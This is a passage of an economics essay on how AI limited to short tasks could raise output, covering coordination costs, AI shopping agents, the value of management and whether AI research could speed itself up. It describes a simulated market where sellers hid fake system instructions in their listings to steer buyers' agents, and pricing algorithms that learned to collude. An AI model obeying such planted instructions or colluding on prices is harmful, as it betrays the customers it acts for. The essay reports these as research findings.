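The formula from Becker and Murphy's model shows how large the gain could be. The table sets *s* at 40%, close to Wallis and North's private share. The match is rough because their measure includes shops and banks but leaves out unpaid time.

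| Fall in the cost of coordination | Gain if teams stay the same | Gain if teams reorganize |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.13 times | 1.16 times |
| 33% | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.59 |
| 90% | 1.60 | 4.6 |

If AI saves people only a little time on coordination, the main benefit is the time itself, but very large savings would let people specialize far more finely than they do now. This is the strongest argument that AI limited to short tasks could have a larger economic effect than automating those tasks alone would allow.

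Computers are a test of how easily the cost of coordination falls. In 1970, 47% of the workers whom Wallis and North classed as transaction workers were clerks, and only 21% were managers. Computers then took over much of the clerks' work, and email made sending a message almost free. If the entire productivity surge from computers, a gain of 9% to 14%, came from cheaper coordination, the formula implies that the cost of coordination fell by only 12% to 18%. If computers instead raised output by 28% over fifty years, the more generous figure considered earlier, the cost fell by 31%.

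Unlike email, AI can read messages, compare offers and propose terms, so a fall of a fifth to a third in coordination costs seems a reasonable guess for short-task AI. A 90% fall would require it to replace much more than clerical work.

### Agents that shop for people

The abilities needed for a saving of this size can be partly tested. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which some AI agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each customer wanted particular items and features, and an order missing even one of them was worth nothing. A complete order was worth twice its average price. For example, suppose a customer wanted outdoor seating and a plate of flautas, which cost $11 on average. The customer would gain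 $12.50 if the agent bought the flautas for $9.50 at a restaurant with outdoor seating, but would lose $9.50 if the restaurant had no tables outside.

When the search tool returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With ordinary keyword search, the leading companies' models still did better than a shopper who picked the cheapest matching menu without knowing about seating. The agents benefited from being able to ask businesses about their features.

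Customers' total gains fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, and they rarely compared offers. Agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, which gave the fastest seller an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones and made speed matter more than quality.

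Newer models may well do better, and a designer could make agents wait for several offers before choosing. Manipulation may be harder to prevent. Some businesses put fake system instructions in their descriptions, telling customers' agents to choose them. These businesses often received all the payments from weaker models, including GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never fell for the trick. But the simulated sellers used a fixed set of tricks, whereas real sellers would learn from their failures.

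### Agents that work in teams

AI agents that work together also have coordination costs. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies Coase's argument to the inside of an AI system, arguing that if every neuron competed with every other for computing resources, the competition would use more of those resources than the useful work.

Teams of AI agents also gain less from specialization than human teams do. In Becker and Murphy's model, specialists do better because they have spent more time learning one task, but copies of one AI model start with the same knowledge. A team of copies gains mostly from working at the same time and checking one another's work.

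That advantage depends on how much of the work can be divided. Suppose one agent needs 100 minutes for a job, and each member of a team adds two minutes of merging. If 90% of the job can be divided, seven agents finish in about 37 minutes. If only 20% can, the fastest team has three agents and takes about 93 minutes, while ten agents take 102 minutes, longer than one agent alone. Translating Bun resembled the 90% case.

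### New costs that cheap messages create

When messages are easier to write, people can end up with more to read. Suppose an employer gets 100 applications for a job and spends three minutes on each, for a total of five hours. If AI lets every applicant apply for ten times as many jobs, the employer faces 50 hours of reading to make the same hire. AI can read the applications too, but employers learn less about applicants from their essays once AI has polished them all. Help that raises one applicant's chances may do nothing for applicants as a whole. Shahidi and colleagues expect this kind of congestion, and they also expect sellers to make their prices harder to compare. They conclude that the net effect on welfare "remain[s] an empirical question".

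Agents also have to know what their owners want. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare instructions to an agent with a contract, since neither can cover every situation. Small, unrelated mistakes by millions of agents roughly cancel out in market prices, but if many agents use the same model and share a bias, prices stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. When a good match depends on many qualities, small errors in the clones add up, and a person does better by meeting two people than by sending a clone to search an unlimited number.

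Conflicts of interest remain even when agents represent their owners perfectly. Suppose a seller would accept $80 and a buyer would pay $100, so a deal would create $20 of value. If each tells an agent to hold out for $15 of it, the agents will never agree and that value won't be created. Hadfield and Koh warn that owners could keep choosing tougher agents until many good deals fail. Some agents may also cooperate in ways that hurt buyers. In experiments, independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude.

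AI might, however, make a few kinds of commitment easier. Two programs that can read each other's code could each be written to cooperate only if the other's code does the same, which solves some problems of trust that people can't solve when they deal with each other only once. But this works only if each side can prove which program is running and predict what it will do, and Hadfield and Koh stress how little anyone can predict about today's AI models.

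### Someone to hold responsible

A contract is worth little if nobody can enforce it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that agents buying scientific data or computer time for a university would need a way to pay. The seller would also need to know whom to pursue if the payment failed. Hadfield and Koh discuss registering agents and assigning liability, with the corporation as one model. *How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes *thin identity*, which connects an agent's acts to the person behind it, from *thick identity*, which identifies an agent with stable goals that the law could hold responsible directly. The paper argues that thin identity isn't enough, just as a law that could punish only Walmart would be inadequate if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage.

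Thin identity should be largely sufficient in the hypothetical, because people would still run every long project and each agent would have an owner nearby. But an owner who is liable for an agent's promises has good reason to read them before they go out, and reading them uses up the attention that limits her span of control. Frey makes the related point in Social Europe that AI's potential will remain limited until regulations, professional norms, insurance and courts have caught up.

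### What people would still have to do

Coordination includes short tasks such as passing on information, searching and drafting. Making a promise believable or settling a conflict of interest takes longer because the other side has to see whether the promise or settlement holds.

| Activity | Short-task AI could | People would still |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a supplier | Search, request quotes and compare them | Judge who will be reliable in two years |
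| Agreeing on a price | Bargain over standard goods | Handle deals where one side could hold up the other |
| Writing a contract | Draft it and look for gaps | Accept the risk and sign |
| Enforcing it | Compare each delivery with the terms | Decide whether to sue, forgive or renegotiate |
| Settling a quarrel between managers | Summarize what each has said | Make a promise that both believe |

Perhaps three of the product manager's 11 hours of talks are status reports, scheduling and requests for facts, which the company's agents could exchange without her. AI could then do 26 of her 40 hours of work instead of 23, and she could run about 2.9 products instead of 2.4. The other eight hours include keeping the engineering lead and the sales director on good terms. That is harder to hand to an agent because, for example, the sales director would want to know whether she meant an apology that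 an agent had written.

Most jobs involve fewer meetings than hers, so a reasonable guess for the whole economy is that the automated share rises from 37.5% to 40%. That raises the ceiling on output at σ = 0.5 from 2.6 to 2.8 times. The automated share already includes the hours saved on coordination, so the table based on Becker and Murphy adds only the benefit of reorganizing into more specialized teams. If the cost of coordination falls by a fifth to a third, that benefit is 2% to 7%, which would raise the ceiling to between 2.8 and 3.0 times.

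## Valuing the management and strategy left to people

With easier coordination included, AI does 26 of the product manager's 40 hours of work. She still spends eight hours on talks, three choosing customers, two deciding whether to continue a project and one deciding what features should do. The estimates so far have treated each of these 14 hours as worth the same as an hour spent on slides. If they are worth more, AI does a smaller share of the work by value than by time, and the ceiling on output is lower.

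In the task model, the value of a kind of work is its *weight*, or how much output would fall if people did slightly less of it. If long-horizon management has a weight of 12%, doing 1% less of it lowers output by 0.12%. No statistic measures this weight, so economists estimate it indirectly from what managers earn and what happens to firms when their management changes.

### What managers earn

In a competitive labor market, a firm pays a manager roughly what it would lose without that one person, so pay is a sensible starting point for valuing management. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), employers outside farming had 155.5 million wage and salary jobs in May 2025, of which 11.1 million, or 7.2%, were in management. Managers earned an average of $145,260 a year, compared with $69,770 for all workers, and received 14.9% of all wages.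 The roughly 204,000 chief executives received 0.5% of all wages.

The 14.9% overstates the value of long-horizon judgment because it includes pay for everything managers do. For example, the category includes 238,000 food service managers, who earn $74,880 on average and spend much of the day on staff schedules, deliveries and complaints, work that mostly has quick feedback.

In other ways the figure is too low. The survey leaves out the self-employed and the owners of unincorporated firms, who make many of the economy's strategic decisions, and it doesn't count year-end bonuses. It also classes people who run building crews as construction workers rather than managers. The figure also excludes the many scientists and engineers who wait years to learn whether they made the right choice, because they aren't managers.

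### When the chief executive is away

A cleaner test would remove managers at random and measure what their firms lose, and illness comes close to doing this. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, linked hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. They compared each firm's results in years when its chief executive was hospitalized with its results in other years under the same person. A ten-day stay lowered operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average. Investment and asset growth also fell, and financial distress became more likely. When other senior managers were hospitalized, the effect was about half as large.

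A firm's poor performance might cause the illness, for instance through stress, or executives might schedule treatment for quiet periods. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, and again with only the deadliest diseases, which nobody would postpone treating. The findings held up both times. If trouble at the firm came first, current performance would also be related to future hospital stays, but it was not.

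Turning this loss into a weight takes a few guesses. Danish employees who spend four to six days in a hospital are absent from work for 39 days that year, compared with seven for those with no hospital stay. Suppose a ten-day stay keeps a chief executive away from work for 40 extra days, or about 18% of a working year. If losing 18% of the executive's time lowers profits by 5.8%, then losing 1% lowers them by about 0.32%. If profits are a fifth of the value the firm adds, the weight of one chief executive's time is about 6%. The weight would be smaller at a large company with many other managers.

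The Danish loss appeared in the firm's accounts quickly, so some of it probably came from work with quick feedback, such as approving purchases or closing a sale. AI might do part of that work. A month's absence also leaves the firm's strategy in place, so the study is little help in estimating what a firm would lose by following a bad strategy for ten years.

Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020), in *CEO behavior and firm performance*, give a better idea of how slowly some of a chief executive's work pays off. They collected diaries from 1,114 chief executives in six countries and used a machine learning algorithm to sort the executives by how they spent their time. "Leaders" mostly held high-level meetings with several parts of the company, while "managers" mostly met individually with people from core functions such as production. Firms that hired leaders did better, but a new chief executive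 took three years to make a difference.

According to *CEOs and Firm Performance*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the typical chief executive spends about 80% of their time on planned activities. Meetings are short, and AI could prepare the agenda and write the minutes, but a firm's owners would need three years to learn whether the right people had met about the right subjects.

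However, Bandiera and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from mismatches, since some firms need a manager and others need a leader, rather than from leaders simply being better executives. In a 2017 draft, they estimated that 17% of the chief executives were a poor match for their firm. Choosing the right chief executive is itself a long-horizon task that no quick test can settle.

### One boss, many workers

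Most managers supervise a small team and never set strategy. In *The Value of Bosses*, Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2012) studied 23,878 workers and their 1,940 bosses at a large service company. Workers handled about ten customer transactions an hour, and a computer recorded their speed. Because workers changed bosses three or four times a year, the economists could compare each worker's performance under different bosses.

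Replacing a boss from the bottom tenth with one from the top tenth raised a team's output by about as much as adding a worker to a team of nine. In a calculation that Lazear and colleagues consider conservative, the average boss added 1.75 times as much output as the average worker, in line with the difference in their pay. At that pay ratio, a boss with nine workers earns about 16% of the team's wages, close to managers' 14.9% share of wages in the whole economy.

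These bosses mainly taught and motivated people, and mostly did not hire or assign tasks. Only about a quarter of a boss's effect on a worker remained a year after the worker moved to another team. The evidence therefore covers a kind of management whose results appear in the daily figures. Much of that management would disappear if AI handled the transactions, since AI agents don't need motivating.

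The model behind the study is also useful for judging how management would work as AI makes each team more productive. If *d* is the boss's effect on a team of one and *N* is the number of workers, the boss's effect on the whole team is

$$d\,N^{1-\theta}$$

At θ = 1, an hour the boss spends with one worker does nothing for the others, as in private tutoring, so the total benefit stays at *d* however large the team is. At θ = 0, the boss's time helps everyone at once, as a lecture does, so the total grows in proportion to the team. At θ = 0.5, a team four times as large gets twice the total benefit.

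The product manager does both kinds of work. Choosing which customers to pursue is like lecturing, because one decision can guide several products. Keeping the engineering lead and the sales director on speaking terms is like tutoring. If the three hours she spends choosing customers served all her products at once, each product would need only 11 more hours of her time, and she could run 3.4 products instead of 2.9.

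The economists Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier built a well-known model of executive pay on the lecture case. Suppose one candidate would make any company 0.1% more valuable than the next-best candidate. That difference is worth $1 million at a $1 billion company and $100 million at a $100 billion company, so the largest companies compete hard for slightly better executives. Gabaix and Landier estimate that differences in talent among top chief executives are worth far less than 1% of a firm's value, but that companies grew so much after 1980 that executives' pay could still rise enormously.

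Their result seems to clash with the Danish one because the comparisons are different. Gabaix and Landier compare an executive with the next-best candidate, while Bennedsen and colleagues compare an executive who is at work with one who is in the hospital. A company can lose a lot when a job goes undone, even if a hundred people could do it nearly equally well. If many management jobs are like that, some of the workers AI displaces could become managers, and management would be less of a bottleneck. But small differences among the best few hundred executives are little evidence that a payroll clerk could do their jobs.

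### Management as a set of routines

A trial in India shows how much a firm can gain from the more routine parts of management. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants and compared them with plants that got none. Adopting the recommended practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year. The plants made fewer faulty goods, worked more efficiently and held less stock, and within three years their owners had opened more plants.

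Many of the practices were record-keeping and checks, such as logging defects every day, noting why a loom had stopped, counting yarn and servicing machines on schedule. Short-task AI could do much of this if cameras or workers supplied the data. So part of what economists measure as the value of good management comes from work AI could do, and firms that lack these routines could gain more from AI than the hours it saves. Well-run firms already have them, so 17% is far too high an estimate for the US economy.

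Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, revisited the plants nine years after the experiment. The plants that had received consulting had dropped about half of the practices but were still much better managed than the others. Many practices had spread within firms, but few had spread between them. Among the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that a manager had left or that the directors had too little time. AI would help with the first problem because it could keep a defect log going after a manager left. It would help less with the directors' lack of time, because somebody still has to decide what to do about the defects.

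According to Bloom and colleagues, the firms had not adopted these profitable practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. If so, cheap advice should be valuable. Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested this in Kenya by giving randomly chosen small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4, and giving the others a standard business guide. On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profits. Owners who were already doing well gained from it, but struggling owners did worse with it than with the guide. Both groups asked for plenty of advice, and the struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems.

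In a few seconds, AI can suggest that a shop cut its prices, but the owner has to judge whether the suggestion suits the shop and may not find out for months. The trial's result resembles what Koning and colleagues found among start-ups using A/B tests, where managers who knew their product category gained the most. Newer models probably give better advice than GPT-4 did. Experiments in which AI runs a small business by itself test how long AI would stay limited to short tasks, which is a separate question. The trial suggests that purely advisory AI can make good judgment more valuable without supplying it to people who lack it.

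### How far ahead planning pays

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that skill at long-range planning brings little advantage, because the world is too unpredictable. In a chaotic system, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose an error in predicting a market doubles every month. Someone who measures today's market 1,000 times more precisely can then predict it only about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Better information and faster thinking therefore help a great deal over days and much less over years. They also observed that people who run companies and countries are usually bright, but their measured intelligence is less exceptional than one would expect if it helped greatly with planning.

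They used the argument to doubt that AI with its own long-range goals would defeat people equipped with short-task AI. The argument also implies that leaving strategy to people would cost the economy little, since AI would not be much better at it.

However, planning can be valuable without accurate prediction. A sailor can't forecast the wind for a whole voyage but still reaches port by holding a course and correcting it. Firms can keep cash in reserve, avoid contracts they can't leave and choose products that would sell under several possible futures. Small advantages also accumulate. Suppose a company makes 100 independent decisions a year, and each adds 1% to its value if right and subtracts 1% if wrong. A company that gets 52 right each year will be worth about 50% more after ten years than an otherwise identical one that gets 50 right.

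This reply shows that long-range judgment can be valuable, as the three-year lag for new chief executives also suggests, but not that decisions need more thinking time as output grows. Barak and Edelman's argument makes such a need less likely, because if extra analysis of the distant future brings little, a company twice as large doesn't need to spend twice as long on its strategy. The conversations that keep people working together look more like tutoring, and would have to increase if companies added people and products.

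### How much weight the remaining work carries

The pay data can be used to correct the automated share. Suppose AI does 40% of the hours in every job, including managers' jobs, and a manager's quick hours are worth only the average wage. The rest of managers' pay, which is 12% of all US wages, is then for long-horizon management. The work AI does in managers' jobs accounts for 3% of all wages, and its work in other jobs accounts for 34%. The automated share therefore falls from 40% by time to 37% by value, which lowers the ceiling on output at σ = 0.5 from 2.8 times to 2.5 times.

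The 2.5 figure depends on displaced workers being able to move into long-horizon management as easily as into any other job. The next table shows the results if they instead all move into the other work left to people, so that the amount of long-horizon management grows only if existing managers' decisions cover more output.

| Effective amount of long-horizon management | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
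|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 1.0 times | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Half as much again | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Twice as much | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Inside a single company, where σ is probably close to zero, output can't grow unless management expands with it. In the Indian textile industry, for example, limits on managers' time kept better-run firms from expanding and driving out badly run ones. Management limits growth less across a whole economy, where σ is higher.

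The first two rows seem most likely for the first decade or so, since some decisions can cover more output but the talks can't. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is then 2.4 to 2.7 times, before the small gain from finer specialization, and at σ = 0.3 it is 1.8 to 2.0 times. The weight of 12% is uncertain, but even at 30%, with no more management than today, the ceiling would be 2.2 times at σ = 0.5 and 1.6 times at σ = 0.3.

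Long-horizon management makes up only about a fifth of the value of the work left to people. Most of the rest is physical work, care, specialist work, jobs that rules reserve for people, and quick tasks that depend on context. Across the economy, these would limit output more than strategy would.

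## Testing whether research would speed up

The gains estimated so far are all one-time. Short-task AI might make the economy two to three times as productive, but growth would then return to its old rate, because the decisions, conversations and physical work left to people would go no faster than before. Research might be different, because new ideas keep adding to output and AI that helps to invent better AI could speed up its own improvement. Whether that happens depends on how much each round of progress helps the next and how much the research tasks left to people hold back the rest.

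### From research to growth

Economists connect research with growth through an *idea production function*:

$$\dot{A}=\delta R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

*A* is the level of technology, and $\dot{A}$ is how much it rises in a year. *R* is research effort, the number of researchers multiplied by how productive they are. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling the effort produces less than twice as many ideas. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, $\delta R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, which falls as technology improves unless research effort keeps rising.

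Ideas get harder to find partly because nobody can discover the same thing twice. For example, AI developers once improved their models with little effort by deleting duplicated text from the training data, but that gain is now used up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that found the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress took more and more research.

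A one-time gain in research therefore produces a one-time gain in technology. Suppose research effort grows 4% a year, λ is 1 and β is 2, so technology improves 2% a year. Then suppose short-task AI immediately makes every researcher 2.5 times as productive, which is about the upper limit for the whole economy in the previous estimates. Technology would improve at 5% a year at first, but only at 3.4% after ten years and 2.6% after 25. By then it would be 40% better than without the AI, which adds about 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. With the two to three extra points expected from the middle automated share, the economy would grow at 6% to 7.5% a year. Even this overstates the gain for laboratory science, where cell cultures and clinical trials would take as long as before.

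Progress can keep accelerating by itself only if a 1% improvement in technology raises the number of new ideas per year by more than 1%, with no extra people or machines. AI research is the field most likely to meet this condition, because AI can do research.

### Weak links in the laboratory

AI research consists of many steps that depend on one another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists designing an improvement, writing tests of the model's performance, building the software to try the idea at scale, catching bugs and merging the idea into a large training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, whose growth models appeared earlier) argued in 2025 that if AI can do only some parts of research, extra computing for AI is worth less and less as it outgrows the number of people doing the other parts.

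According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code, and the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

### Two conditions for progress to sustain itself

Tadepalli asks when AI research would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. Older models add up all research effort into a single number, which implies that enough first-year students could replace the best researcher at OpenAI. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that depend on one another, as in the task-based growth model, and lets AI improve in two ways. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much research a unit of computing produces on those tasks, which determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can run.

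When technology improves by 1%, the share of tasks left to people shrinks by μ% and efficiency rises by η%. Progress sustains itself only if

$$r_C=\frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}>1 \quad\text{and}\quad r_E=\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}>1$$

The capability return, $r_C$, exceeds 1 if doubling the total research done so far more than doubles the ceiling that human tasks place on research. The efficiency return, $r_E$, exceeds 1 if that doubling more than doubles the automated labor that the same chips supply. Neither return can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, a laboratory can produce more and more code but must still wait for people to decide what to test. If only capability improves, the same number of automated researchers must cover more and more kinds of work.

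In a period of steady growth, both returns are ratios of growth rates that somebody can measure:

$$r_E=\frac{g_\nu}{g_R}\qquad r_C=\frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Here $g_\nu$ is the growth of efficiency, $g_R$ the growth of research staff and $g_h$ the growth of AI's time horizon, all on a logarithmic scale. The index *k*, explained earlier, converts a longer horizon into a larger share of tasks, and *s* is the share of the horizon's growth that came from better software rather than more computing. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, staff at leading laboratories 2.4-fold and the time horizon 6.9-fold. With *k* at 1.31, *s* at 46% and σ at 0.61, the capability return is 3.45 and the efficiency return is 1.07. Each doubling of research would raise the human ceiling about 11-fold but make AI only 2.1 times as efficient, barely enough to double research again.

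Because every input is uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only capability was sufficient in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

Efficiency growth affects the result more than all other factors combined. Both conditions held in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those with the slowest fifth. The baseline is an average of four estimates that disagree widely. The last column shows what the efficiency return would be if each estimate alone were correct.

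| What the estimate measures | Growth a year | Weight | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2 times | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Improvements in training that help at any scale | 1.1 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

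Only the top row measures the cost of running AI, the input the model requires, but it relies on a few openly available AI models over a short period.

The model also leaves out the computing that experiments use. This omission is serious because one estimate puts experiments at 90% of the computing that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024. If experimental computing counts as a research input like staff, research inputs have grown 3.2-fold a year, the efficiency return drops to 0.80, and the condition fails. Tadepalli includes this case only as the edge of the range. How much a chip shortage would slow research depends on whether researchers can make do with fewer experiments. In the best-known attempt to measure this, labor easily replaced computing when the economists counted all research computing. Labor could not replace computing at all when they counted only experiments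 at the scale of the largest models.

In the hypothetical, the capability condition is decisive. Tadepalli gets 3.45 by assuming that AI's time horizon keeps growing as it has since 2023. If AI stopped at tasks with quick feedback, the share of research left to people would stop shrinking, and the capability return would be zero however fast efficiency improved. Research would still speed up, but only until the work left to people limited its pace.

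### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues take a simpler route to a similar question. They follow one loop: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps people find better algorithms. Progress in AI sustains its own acceleration if the loop returns more than it receives, which requires

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The fraction is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI's capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The last term, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point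 raises research productivity ($\varepsilon_{R,C}$) by at least 15%.

The evidence for the middle term is limited. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Engineers at Anthropic later said that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. If so, each point raised their productivity by about 9%, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' work is only part of research. But the effect of each point has probably been rising, so the loop could still cross the threshold.

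A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. At 9% a point, each 1% of extra progress leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on. The total is 2.3%, so AI would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as without the loop. If AI had made engineers only twice as productive, the same calculation would give 1.4 times. In either case, the pace would settle at the higher level instead of rising forever. A measured doubling in the speed of AI progress is therefore poor evidence that progress has become self-sustaining.

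The paper also describes how acceleration could stay confined to work that is easy to check. AI might become excellent at tuning algorithms, since a program can score every attempt, without getting better at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Even within AI research, the speed-up may run out. Suppose training a model takes 50 units of computing in a process that AI can improve and 50 in one that it can't. Eliminating the first 50 would only halve the total. According to the paper, AI will probably help most with jobs like making models cheaper to run, where results cost little to check, and least with designing new model architectures, where they cost a lot. If so, the speed-up from short-task AI would come from the jobs where improvements run out soonest.

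### What OpenAI has measured

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own figures, its research staff were using agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work by mid-August. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

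The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, not how much they accomplish, so it doesn't mean that each researcher has gained three colleagues. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a human to intervene at least once. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with unclear outcomes. Researchers are running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI notes that its computing supply has also grown a great deal.

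Agents have made more difference to support work. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them. This is an example of a short task disappearing from a research organization. High-level planning still accounts for a tiny fraction of what the agents write.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

Anthropic divided the work of developing its models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is the closest published figure to the share of AI research that has been automated. But Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and it published only totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks Claude took over.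 Claude may also have taken over the easiest work first.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below twofold, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but found it plausible that the overall speed-up was more than twofold.

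METR then sent staff to look. Over eleven weeks they examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* give the main figures:

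| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Productivity reported by staff using the most capable internal model | 12 |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration, and it found no sign of a bottleneck that would soon stop it. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

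METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, because benchmarks contain no other kind. These are also the tasks that short-task AI can do and that developers can most easily train for. Benchmark progress could therefore double with little change in the ability to choose a good research question.

Weak links would produce the gap between 12 times and 1.9 times. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, a twelvefold speedup on 52% of the work and none on the rest makes the whole 1.9 times as fast. The gap could also mean that people misjudge how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people rarely answer such questions accurately.

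Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A reader replying to a post by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa considers an engineer who used to spend half the day coding. If coding takes no time and the other half is strictly necessary, the engineer can do at most twice as much research, which needs only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code means either that much of the new code adds little or that research can use extra code in place of other work. Kwa argues that the gain to researchers could be large, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

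### What people still do, and how much it would slow research

At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic's situation sounds similar. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

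Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected roughly this arrangement, at least for a while. They described AI first speeding up researchers who still check everything, then handling parts of projects while people set the direction, and finally running the whole research cycle. The interviewees agreed much less about what would follow. Those at universities doubted an intelligence explosion more than those at leading AI companies, who know more about recent progress but also have more reason to believe an explosion will happen. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the numbers are a poor guide to opinion in the field.

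The hypothetical stops at the middle stage, where the possible speedup in research depends on how much of the work consists of choosing questions and judging results. Nobody has published that share, so the table uses three possible values. The calculations use the ceiling formula from the task model and assume plentiful computing for both agents and experiments. The number of years is how far ahead the laboratory would end up. For example, research staff already grow 2.4-fold a year, so a laboratory that made research 11 times as productive would have the effort it would otherwise have reached 2.8 years later.

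| Research work left to people | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times, 1.2 years ahead | 4 times, 1.6 years | 5.9 times, 2.1 years |
| 30% | 5.6 times, 2.0 years | 11 times, 2.8 years | 22 times, 3.6 years |
| 10% | 27 times, 3.8 years | 100 times, 5.4 years | 370 times, 6.9 years |

Human judgment would therefore not prevent a burst of progress, which could be dramatic, but AI research would then return to its ordinary pace, a few years ahead of schedule. The top two rows seem more realistic than the bottom one, since humans still lead 74% of the work at Anthropic. People could make their share of the work go further, because they can direct hundreds of experiments with one good question and sometimes use cheap automatic tests instead of guessing which method will work. But if an idea has to be tested at full scale to tell whether it is good, the laboratory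 can afford only a few such tests, and the choice among ideas matters more.

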